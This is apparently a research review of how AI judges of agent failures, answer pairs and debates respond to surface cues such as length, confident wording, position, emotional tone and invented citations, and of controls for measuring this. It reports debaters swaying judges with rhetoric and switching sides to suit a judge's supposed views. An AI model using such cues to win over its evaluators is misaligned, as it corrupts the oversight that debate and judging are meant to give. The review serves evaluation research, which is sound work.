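Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested data for judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step where it went wrong. To do this properly, a judge has to compare steps. For example, in one run the agent says a book is ready to be put in its place, although an earlier step showed that the book wasn't there.

One benchmark contains failures made by inserting an instruction that caused an error at a chosen step. In 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, a simple classifier that looked at the words of each step separately found the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1, reading the whole log, found it in 58.8% of runs. An even simpler rule, picking the last step with any written reasoning, worked in 310 runs because the agent stopped writing out its reasoning after the inserted error.

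Xu and Gao trained small language models as judges on these labels, and the judges scored between 99.7% and 100%. When they filled the blank steps after the error with plausible reasoning, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on these labels, fell by at most 9. The labels were correct, but the trained judges had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. The experiment covers only one agent and two model sizes, so it doesn't show how common this problem is.

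Deliberately inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. In a second benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Both scored 50.3% overall, so this difference is visible only when the two types of error are scored separately. Some of it may come from the kinds of task in which each type appeared. Debaters assigned to defend a wrong answer may also leave clues that an honestly mistaken model would not.

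Sometimes the labels themselves follow a surface rule. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that only 11.1% of failures in one benchmark had a decisive step that could be confirmed by replaying the run. In the rest, the labelled step was usually the one where the agent gave up, so choosing the last step every time was nearly always right. On the confirmed failures, predicting the step from its position did little better than chance.

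Other tests remove the end of a text. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on only the first 40 or 50% of each response in preference data, and they did about as well as models trained on full responses. Elasky and colleagues found that verdicts on the opening speeches alone matched verdicts on full debates for 94 to 99% of questions. This shows that the rebuttals rarely changed the verdict, but the judges may well have been following the content, since opening speeches also contain arguments.

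### Four controls for debate transcripts

The same method gives four controls for a set of debates. Here is what each would leave of the debate about 91.

| Control | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Question only | Is 91 a prime number? |
| Length and order | "Yes" speaks first, with 52 words; "no" speaks second, with one equation |
| Masked tone | "… is without any doubt …" and "no serious … would … the …", against "… × … = …" |
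| Wrong question | Both speeches, under a question about a short story |

A newly trained model that sees only the question will beat chance if the answers are lopsided, for instance if "yes" is right more often than "no". Rebalancing the questions fixes that. A capable judge may also beat chance because it knows the answer or can work it out. Researchers call a judge that sees no arguments a blind judge, and its score is the baseline that the debate has to improve on. If the judge's verdicts hardly change once it sees the speeches, it may be relying on its prior beliefs.

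The length-and-order control needs only a small model trained on word counts and speaking positions. If this model scores above chance, a judge trained on these debates could gain accuracy by following length or order. If it scores at chance but the judge still prefers long speeches, the judge probably learned that preference elsewhere, such as in earlier training on human preferences.

For masked tone, researchers replace nouns, main verbs, adjectives and numbers with blanks, and keep hedges, assurances and punctuation. The blanks still show how long each speech is, so researchers should compare the score with the one for length and order. Any improvement suggests that phrasing correlates with being right. Words like "not" affect an argument's meaning but were also BERT's strongest cue, so this control is worth running both with and without them.

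The wrong-question control adapts a method from *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023), which replaced one part of an input with the same part of a random other example and counted how often the model changed its answer. For a debate, the judge would see both speeches under another debate's question and could answer "neither". A judge that keeps picking the same winner isn't checking whether the speeches answer the question. Without the "neither" option, a judge could have a good reason to pick a speech that says "7 × 13 = 91", because that is true under any question.

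Replacing the question is more informative than deleting it, because a solution often reveals the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) deleted the questions from mathematics problems and found that the solutions' scores changed little, but the questions may still have been clear from the solutions. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models answering multiple-choice items without the question sometimes recalled facts and eliminated options rather than using shallow tricks.

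*Poolwise* (2026) kept the response and replaced the prompt. Two of its reward models scored the original prompt above three related ones in at least 94% of cases, so their scores clearly depended on the prompt. With a fixed reply in place of the response, they still scored the original prompt highest in 43% and 47% of cases, where chance is 25%, so part of their preference came from the prompt itself. A debate version could check for this by putting the same two neutral speeches under both questions.

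A model can become more accurate while relying less on the question. Elazar and colleagues found that giving GPT-3 more worked examples made it more accurate but less likely to change its answer when they swapped part of the input.

Comparing total scores isn't enough to tell whether a judge does more than a control. Xu and Gao also count the gains, *G*, the share of items that only the judge gets right, and the losses, *L*, the share that only the simple predictor gets right:

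judge's accuracy − predictor's accuracy = *G* − *L*.

In the second benchmark, GPT-4.1 and the one-turn classifier were each right on 82 of 163 failures. Only 36 of these were the same, so GPT-4.1 was doing something different from the classifier.

### What a high or low score can prove

A cue in the data doesn't prove that a judge with access to the full transcript uses it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained the RoBERTa model on language-inference data with known give-aways. They took examples that a simple cue-based model could label and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. On the SNLI examples, RoBERTa got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A model that only counted short word sequences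 got 16% right across all of these examples.

RoBERTa used the context even though it could often have answered without it, while BERT did not use the claims in Niven and Kao's task. RoBERTa had hundreds of thousands of training examples and BERT about a thousand, which may explain the difference. Xu and Gao's judges also differed in which cues they used on identical logs, and only those trained on the labels depended on where the reasoning stopped. To find out whether a particular judge uses a cue, researchers have to run the style test on full transcripts.

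A low score doesn't prove that the data are clean either. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by hiding labels in SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Neither word was useful alone, but a model that saw both could read off every label.

They also found a natural case. A model that read only SNLI's hypotheses scored 70.1%. A model that also read the last noun of each premise scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the first model got wrong. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The second model correctly answered "contradiction", probably because people facing a camera in photo captions are usually smiling.

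The same thing could happen in debates. Suppose the longer speech is always right on science questions and always wrong on history questions, with equal numbers of each. The question-only control and the length-and-order control would each score 50%, but a judge that sees the whole transcript could score 100% by identifying the subject and comparing the lengths. A control that combined the question with the word counts would catch this cue, but researchers would have to think of that combination first.

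## Tests that change the style and keep the argument

Researchers can test whether a judge uses a cue by making a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of a text and keeps the rest, and seeing whether the verdict changes. They swap two answers to test for order, or pad an answer with repetition to test for length. They can also make the tone more certain, attach an invented citation, or add headings and bold type. For example, they might change "7 × 13 = 91" to "It is beyond dispute that 7 × 13 = 91", which adds no reason to think that 91 isn't prime.

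### Counting changed verdicts

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after an edit. Some would have changed anyway, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every unedited prompt twice and calculated

excess flip rate = flip rate after the edit − flip rate after a plain repetition.

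If the judge gives probabilities, researchers can also measure how far they move. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the judge gives to the edited answer's side in pair *i* before the edit, and *q*ᵢ the probability after it. Over *n* pairs,

average shift = (1/*n*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ).

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B in four pairs, and researchers then pad B in each pair. The table gives the judge's probability that B is better.

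| Pair | Original | Original, sent again | B padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Only the verdict on pair 3 flips, so the flip rate is 25%. Repetition flips no verdicts, so the excess is also 25 percentage points. The average shift is (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.05)/4 = 0.10, while repetition moves the probabilities by about 0.01.

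Padding helps B in all four pairs, but the flip rate counts only the one where the verdict changes. The other three matter if the judge's confidence is the reward, because padding then raises the reward for B's author in every pair. Shifts that leave the verdict unchanged are common. For four of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, a typical judge that gives probabilities moved by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts. The average shift can also hide an effect. If padding moves the judge toward B in half of the pairs and away from B in the other half, the shifts cancel out.

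### Twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, a set of 4,504 edited pairs of answers that covers twelve biases. Seven concern how an answer is written: its length, citations, formatting, assertiveness, flattery of the user, emotional tone and use of specific details. Two concern the context. In one, the prompt claims that most people prefer a particular answer. In the other, the words "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" appear between the answers, which makes the second look like a correction of the first. The last three are the answer's position, the author's stated gender and the author's stated race.

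The pairs came from a dataset in which people had marked the better answer, so the labels record human preferences rather than verified correctness. For the seven writing biases, one language model removed the cue from the preferred answer and added it to the other. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. Two people checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the intended cue was present in 95 and that the same answer was still better in 97.

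The benchmark's score, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. Leaving out verdicts that were wrong from the start helps separate bias from lack of ability. Here are the scores of eight of the 18 judges, in per cent.

| Judge | Type | Length | Assertiveness | Position | All biases | Accuracy before edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
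| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 11.2 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 83.9 |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 30.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 41.2 | 17.7 | 45.8 | 22.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompted | 66.0 | 35.3 | 52.8 | 35.2 | 69.1 |
| Auto-J-13B | Trained to judge | 73.8 | 45.5 | 15.5 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Prometheus-7B | Trained to judge | 51.2 | 68.4 | 30.8 | 42.4 | 66.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama | Reward model | 15.5 | 6.3 | – | 11.4 | 83.0 |
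| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2 | 20.7 | – | 23.3 | 83.1 |

The reward models have no position score because they score each answer separately. The two in the table are equally accurate on unedited pairs, but one is twice as sensitive to the cues. The language models trained specifically as judges did worse than most of the prompted ones. They are small and built on older models, so the specialised training may not be the cause.

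The score counts only flips from right to wrong. Over all the biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only two points. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. The cues clearly swayed GPT-3.5-Turbo, but much of Claude's 10.2% could be inconsistency, which a second run on the unedited pairs would have helped to measure.

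### Training a judge on edited answers

Zhou and colleagues also tried to train these biases away. For each ordinary pair of answers, GPT-4o wrote additional answers that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed a cue. Zhou and colleagues then trained two judges to reject these answers. One judge writes out its reasoning and received a reward for each correct verdict, and the other is a reward model trained to score the preferred answer above all the others. The table compares each with a judge given the same kind of training without the additional answers. All four judges started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures are percentages.

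| Judge | Training data | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, edited | Bias sensitivity | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes reasoning | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 |
| Writes reasoning | With cues | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 74.3 | 58.4 | 30.4 | 62.3 |
| Reward model | With cues | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 58.3 |

Bias sensitivity fell by about half in the first judge and by more in the second. But both retrained judges were about five points more accurate on the edited pairs than on the unedited ones. A judge that ignored style should score about the same on both, because the edits don't change which member of a pair is better. The difference suggests that the judges learned to distrust the style cues.

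The judges could plausibly have learned to reject the more assertive answer from this data, because the answers that GPT-4o wrote to display a writing cue were always wrong. JudgeBiasBench also puts its writing cues on the worse answer, so a judge that follows this rule scores better on it. The retrained judges may have replaced one shortcut with its opposite. They also lost about four points on JudgeBench, a benchmark of answers with checkable correctness, although results on other general benchmarks were mixed.

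### Putting the cue on the better answer

Cue-conflicting pairs, which put the cue on the worse answer, cannot by themselves reveal a judge that distrusts the cue. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also added padding and invented citations to the better answer. They tested seven language models as judges, five of them from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text.

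The typical typed decision model was right in 66% of the unedited pairs used for the citation test. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised this to 81%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. If the test had added citations only to worse answers, the model would have seemed to improve. Distrusting these citations may have been sensible, since some were implausible, but the model was still reacting to the citation instead of comparing the answers.

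Padding gave a similar result. All five language models from 2026 rejected the better answer too often when it was padded, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. A test that pads only the worse answer would therefore miss the problem in the newer models.

The order of the answers matters much less than it used to. When the answers swapped places, the two language models from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per hundred than expected by chance. None of the 2026 language models changed more than six beyond chance. All eight typed decision models still had a position bias, even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

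Emotional tone had the strongest effect on the typed decision models, and the newer language models were no less sensitive to it than the older ones. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. But both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and the better one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. One angry rewrite began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" This opening makes the explanation less clear as well as angrier, so a person might reasonably prefer the other answer. The result is weak evidence that tone can make a judge accept something false.

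A judge's confidence partly predicts whether a change in style will flip its verdict. For most of the cues, the typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. An emotional tone, or a citation on the better answer, flipped even confident verdicts.

### Confident and hedged wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether judges reward confidence, using 823 instructions that each had a correct and an incorrect answer. It added phrases such as "very confidently" or "I'm not completely certain" to one answer, both or neither. The table gives the accuracy of two of the five judges, in per cent.

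| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 77.0 | 93.3 |
| Plain | Confident | 84.1 | 95.1 |
| Confident | Plain | 67.4 | 90.9 |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8 | 88.3 |
| Hedged | Confident | 52.2 | 90.3 |

Both judges favored plain wording most, then confident wording, then hedging. Making the wrong answer sound more confident helped them reject it. This effect would have been hard to see in a test that changed both answers at once. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs assertive wrong answers with hedged correct ones, so when a judge picks the wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether the assertive wording or the hedging influenced the choice.

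In a related task, people marked answers to factual questions against a reference answer, and the wording barely affected them. They were right about 87.3% of plain answers, 87.3% of confident ones and 87.0% of hedged ones, in a sample of 100. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of another model's correct answers when the wording was plain, but only 73.7% when it was hedged. Some of the hedges changed the claim as well as the tone, though. Opening with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" partly withdraws the claim, and a strict marker could fail the answer for that.

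A judge's bias toward a style also depends on its prompt, so a measurement of that bias applies only to the model and prompt tested together. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and measured how far the outcome probabilities moved. The shift was 0.04 to 0.11 with an ordinary prompt, at most 0.02 with one alternative prompt, and 0.08 to 0.14 with another.

### Changing a fact and keeping the style

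A judge that never changed its verdict would pass every style test, so researchers also need the truth test. The two results are most useful when compared. If corrupting a decisive fact changes 8% of verdicts and padding changes 7%, the judge hardly distinguishes a factual error from added length.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) combines both kinds of edit in one benchmark. It takes a good answer, damages a copy, and has the judge choose between the two, so the right verdict is known without human labels. One edit corrupts the numbers in the copy, and another pads it with repeated sentences. The other three cut off the end, shuffle the sentences, or delete names. The judge sees each pair in both orders.

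KC tried this on a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, with ten answers in each of four languages.

| Language | Chose the original | Chose the padded copy | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 7.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 25.0% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 17.5% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 17.5% | 48% |

The first column covers all five kinds of damage, and the second covers only the padded pairs. KC concludes that length misleads the judge more in Hindi than in English, but there were only 40 padded comparisons per language, and the difference is ten verdicts against three. The design also tests for truth by corrupting a number, but the published scores don't show how often the judge detected this, because the first column combines all the edits.

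The last column also shows why researchers should count individual flips. In English, the judge's verdict depended on the order in 37% of pairs. The switches went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the judge chose the original only seven points more often when it came first, which looks like a small position bias.

Lukassen and colleagues tested the truth of reasoning with better answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to have nonsensical reasoning but the same final result. The typical typed decision model lowered its probability for the rewritten answer by 0.83, so it responded to more than style. But this was an easy test. One of the rewritten answers worked out the price of a pen from "the square root of a dragon's scale". A judge can reject that without checking any steps, but it would have to do the multiplication to reject "7 × 17 = 91". Small errors can have far less effect,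 as in the RM-Bench example about Schrödinger's cat.

### When an edit changes too much

Language models write most of these edits, and they often change more than the instructions ask for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. For one review, a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if changing the first letter had raised the score.

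Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o took the corrected review and made it begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions have correct spelling, so comparing them leaves only the effect of the first letter, which is zero here. In general, let *y* be a text with the feature, *y*′ a rewrite without it, and *y*″ a rewrite of *y*′ that restores it. If *R* is the reward, then

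single-rewrite estimate = average of *R*(*y*) − *R*(*y*′),

double-rewrite estimate = average of *R*(*y*″) − *R*(*y*′).

In the example, the first difference is −2.0 and the second is 0. Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average if the side effects of rewriting are the same whether the model adds or removes the feature, and if their effect on the reward does not depend on the text's other features.

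For length, the first assumption is doubtful. A model that lengthens a text may invent new claims, while one that shortens it can only drop them, so *y*″ may contain claims that *y*′ lacks. Even so, double rewriting gave much smaller length effects than simply comparing the scores of long and short answers, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This is a reason for caution about correlations between length and reward, such as those of Singhal and colleagues, because longer answers also differ in content.

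Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test four reward models and three prompted judges. They produced 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Neither version is correct by definition, so they compared the models' choices with the majority of three people. The models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of pairs on average. Reward models chose lists about as often as people did. Prompted judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. The vagueness results are less relevant to style because making an answer vague removes specific claims.

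They then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature, much as Zhou and colleagues did. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models had not favoured these features more than people did. Comparing the models with people revealed the overcorrection, which would have raised scores on a benchmark that puts every cue on the worse answer.

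### Noise that looks like bias

An edit that changes only spelling can push verdicts in one direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave judges short passages about questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. The judges had to decide whether each passage favoured one person, the other or neither. "Bias" in the title means social bias in the passage, not the judge's preference for a style.

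Adding typos to about a quarter of the words changed the verdicts as follows.

| Judge | From "neither" to one person | From one person to "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole passage to reach a neutral verdict but only a fragment to favour someone. In the weaker judges, then, the errors caused by noise do not cancel out. Ryu and colleagues did not have people check whether the passages kept their meaning, but the typos did not add or remove words. If a rewrite meant to change the tone also changes the spelling, researchers could mistake the effect of the spelling for an effect of tone.

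An equally large edit unrelated to the feature under test is a better control than sending the same prompt twice. The three open models ran with random sampling switched off, so an identical prompt should produce an identical verdict, and the excess flip rate would then count every flip caused by typos as bias. Lukassen and colleagues used an unrelated edit as a control when they added notes about an answer's author. Notes that the author was, for example, female or a refugee changed a median of 3 verdicts per hundred beyond chance, and a note that the author was a software engineer changed 4, so the typed decision models were reacting to the presence of a note rather than the identity in it.

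The gender and race scores in JudgeBiasBench lack such a control. Adding a statement of gender or race to the preferred answer flipped between 15% and 55% of the reward models' correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as discrimination, but an answer that opens with an irrelevant personal statement is also slightly worse. Adding a neutral statement of the same length instead would show how much of the effect comes from identity.

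### Why debates are harder to edit

All of these experiments edited answers, not debates. In a debate, the speeches refer to one another. If an edit removes a sentence that the opponent quotes, the opponent seems to have invented the quote, and the judge may change the verdict for that reason. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) instead builds the manipulation into whole dialogues, which people then judge. Debate may also offer some protection against style, because an opponent can point out that a long speech repeats itself or that a citation is invented. Flip rates for answers could therefore overstate how much style matters in debates, or understate it if both debaters have learned which cues sway the judge.

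## Experiments on whole debates: order, rhetoric and prior belief

In experiments on whole debates, two sides compete for one verdict, which is closer to how developers would use an AI judge. Researchers can also ask the judge for a verdict before the debate begins, to see how much its final verdict reflects its prior belief.

### Rhetoric in detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used four short mystery stories with known culprits. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The thief is Fiona, a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. Another guest, the Colonel, has a suit with large pockets. For each story, one AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom online readers had found most suspicious. Each debater spoke three times, to retell the events, then to accuse its suspect,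 and then to rebut the other side.

The researchers generated one plain debate per story, and then versions in which one side used one of four kinds of rhetoric. With anchoring, the debater keeps returning to its opening point and measures everything else against it. With fallacies, it reasons badly, for instance by pretending that only two explanations exist. With jargon, it describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language. With verbosity, it speaks at greater length and adds a second reason for its accusation. The researchers gave each kind to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, and wrote two versions of each:

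4 stories × (1 plain + 4 kinds × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates.

Of the four, only jargon is close to a pure style cue. Verbosity adds new facts, so a judge that responds to it may be responding to evidence, and fallacies change the reasoning.

The researchers excluded 31 people who failed a check or read implausibly fast, leaving 369 human judges. Each judge read one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

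### The shift toward the manipulated side

Call the side that speaks first A and the other side B. Let *X* be 1 if A used the rhetoric, −1 if B did, and 0 in a plain debate. The researchers fitted the model

logit P(choose A) = α + β*X*,

where logit means the log-odds. Here α measures the general preference for side A, and β measures the pull of the rhetoric. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. Converted back into probabilities, they mean that people choose A 69.3% of the time when A uses the rhetoric and 52.0% of the time when B does. Half of that difference is the average shift toward the manipulated side, 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers spread participants over the debates on a fixed schedule that took no account of their opinions, so prior beliefs are an unlikely explanation for the shift.

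The separate estimates are much less certain.

| Rhetoric | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

All four intervals include zero, because only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each kind of rhetoric. The experiment therefore shows that this mixture of rhetoric sways people, but not that jargon alone does.

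The raw percentages also don't match the model's assumption that rhetoric helps both sides equally. Side A won 70.8% of the verdicts on plain debates, 66.9% when A used the rhetoric and 49.7% when B did. Compared with plain debates, rhetoric helped B by 21 points and didn't help A. Only 72 people read plain debates, so chance may explain the imbalance. Even so, the 8.6-point estimate comes mainly from comparing the two conditions with rhetoric, so it is a poor guide to what rhetoric adds to a plain speech.

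Recognising the rhetoric did not make people better judges. About 30% of those who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used it. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other readers, but they were about equally likely to name the culprit correctly (52% against 51%). The rhetoric was on the true side about as often as on the false one, so distrusting it prevented about as many right verdicts as wrong ones. AI judges that learn to distrust a style cue can have the same problem.

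### How the researchers chose the debates

Six AI judges read each manipulated debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one judge changed its verdict toward the manipulated side, compared with the plain debate, and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise they regenerated it. Ordinary debates in which a debater happens to use jargon or talk at length could therefore show a smaller shift, or none. The selected debates are a better guide to what might happen when developers train debaters against an AI judge, since that training also favours speeches that move the judge.

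Because of this screening, the six models' verdicts are not evidence of how susceptible AI judges are to rhetoric. The models named the culprit in 78% of verdicts when the rhetoric favored the culprit's accuser and in 28% when it favored the other side, but the selection guaranteed a gap in that direction. Rhetoric didn't change the verdicts of one of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in two of the stories. It was correct on all 17 versions of one and wrong on all 17 versions of the other.

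The design also gives the opponent no chance to respond to the manipulation, a protection that debate is supposed to provide. The researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent never points out a fallacy or explains the jargon. The shift might be smaller in a live debate, where the opponent could do both.

### Speaking first and speaking last

Order seemed to matter more than rhetoric in the detective debates. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. However, the debater accusing the real culprit always spoke first in the same two stories, so the gap could reflect the stories rather than the order.

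The votes of the stories' online readers are a rough measure of how hard each mystery was. In the two stories where the true side spoke first, 82% and 58% of the votes on the culprit were for "guilty". In the two where it spoke second, 88% and 66% were. Readers did no worse on the second pair, which makes a real order effect more likely. But the judges saw only the evidence a language model had selected for the debates, and this evidence may have been less convincing in the second pair.

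The six AI judges did not share the human preference for the first speaker. On the four plain debates, they chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people did so in 51 of 72.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that the second speaker had an advantage with an AI judge. The study compared simultaneous and sequential debates. In a simultaneous debate, neither debater sees the other's speech until the round is over, so researchers can show the judge the same speeches in either order. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's speech before answering it and has the last word. Four models debated 145 questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate.

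Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would rarely win fewer than 128 or more than 162 by chance. The second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

This may reflect a stronger case rather than a bias toward whichever text comes last, because the second speaker can rebut the first, who cannot reply. Swapping the speeches, a common remedy for order effects, would make a sequential debate incoherent, because each reply refers to the speech before it. The same asymmetry arises in training when a critic speaks last.

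### Arguments chosen to suit the judge

The second speaker may also have had the easier side to defend. Before each sequential debate, Carro and colleagues let the first debater choose its side. They had already established each model's opinion by asking every question repeatedly and in different words. They then described the judge as someone likely to disagree with that opinion. When a model put duty above retribution, for example, they described a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes. The models switched to the judge's supposed side far more often than they did without a description.

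The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received this persona and had instructions to be objective, so the experiment shows that debaters try to suit the judge but not that the tactic works. It may even have backfired, because the first speaker often chose the side it disagreed with and left the second speaker with the side that language models tend to favour. If Haiku also favoured that side, the second speaker would have won more often for a reason unrelated to speaking order.

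Other results from the experiment fit this explanation. Debaters won more often when they defended their own opinions, including in simultaneous debates, where each model argued both sides. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing what the models believed, it rated the arguments *against* their own opinions as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If the verdicts had followed GPT-5-chat's quality ratings, those arguments should have won more often. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) found in *Debatable Intelligence* that strong models rank debate speeches by quality much as people do, so such ratings have some value, though a good speech can still defend a false claim.

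Haiku was also very consistent, with about 85% of its verdicts going to the same side when different debaters argued the same question. Carro and colleagues attribute much of this consistency to prior belief. But some of the questions are lopsided, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, and an AI judge with no prior opinion might also pick the same side each time because that side has better arguments. Carro and colleagues measured the debaters' opinions but not Haiku's, so either explanation is possible.

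### Verdicts before and after the debate

For their next experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics. Each pair depends on a more general belief. For example, somebody who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably also think that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, when in fact it banned them. About half of the judges in each condition held the true general belief and half the false one. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

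The study covers 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 by AI judges. Its main result for people comes from the 92 participants who each judged one debate alone. Their accuracy on the same statements rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant in place of the debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

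The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, because a sample of 92 leaves a margin of error of about ten points either way. The percentages correspond to 38 right verdicts before the debate and 53 after it. Nineteen people corrected a wrong verdict, and only four abandoned a right one. Of the 39 people who were wrong at the end, 35 had been wrong from the start and the debate did not change their minds.

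AI judges without any assigned belief gave mixed results. These are their accuracies in per cent.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's six-point fall narrowly misses the usual threshold. Most of these models probably knew many of the facts from training, so the debates could add little. The debaters also had no sources that the judges lacked.

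Carro and colleagues then wrote a general belief into the AI judges' instructions, the true belief in half of the runs and the false one in the other half. The next table compares the results with those for people who already held such beliefs.

| Judge | True belief: before → after | False belief: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
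| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100.0 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was right 93% of the time under one instruction and 8% of the time under the other. It read the same debates both times, so style cannot explain the difference. Debate brought the two groups of people closer together but moved the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further apart. A judge that already leans one way may accept the arguments for its own side and find fault with the rest.

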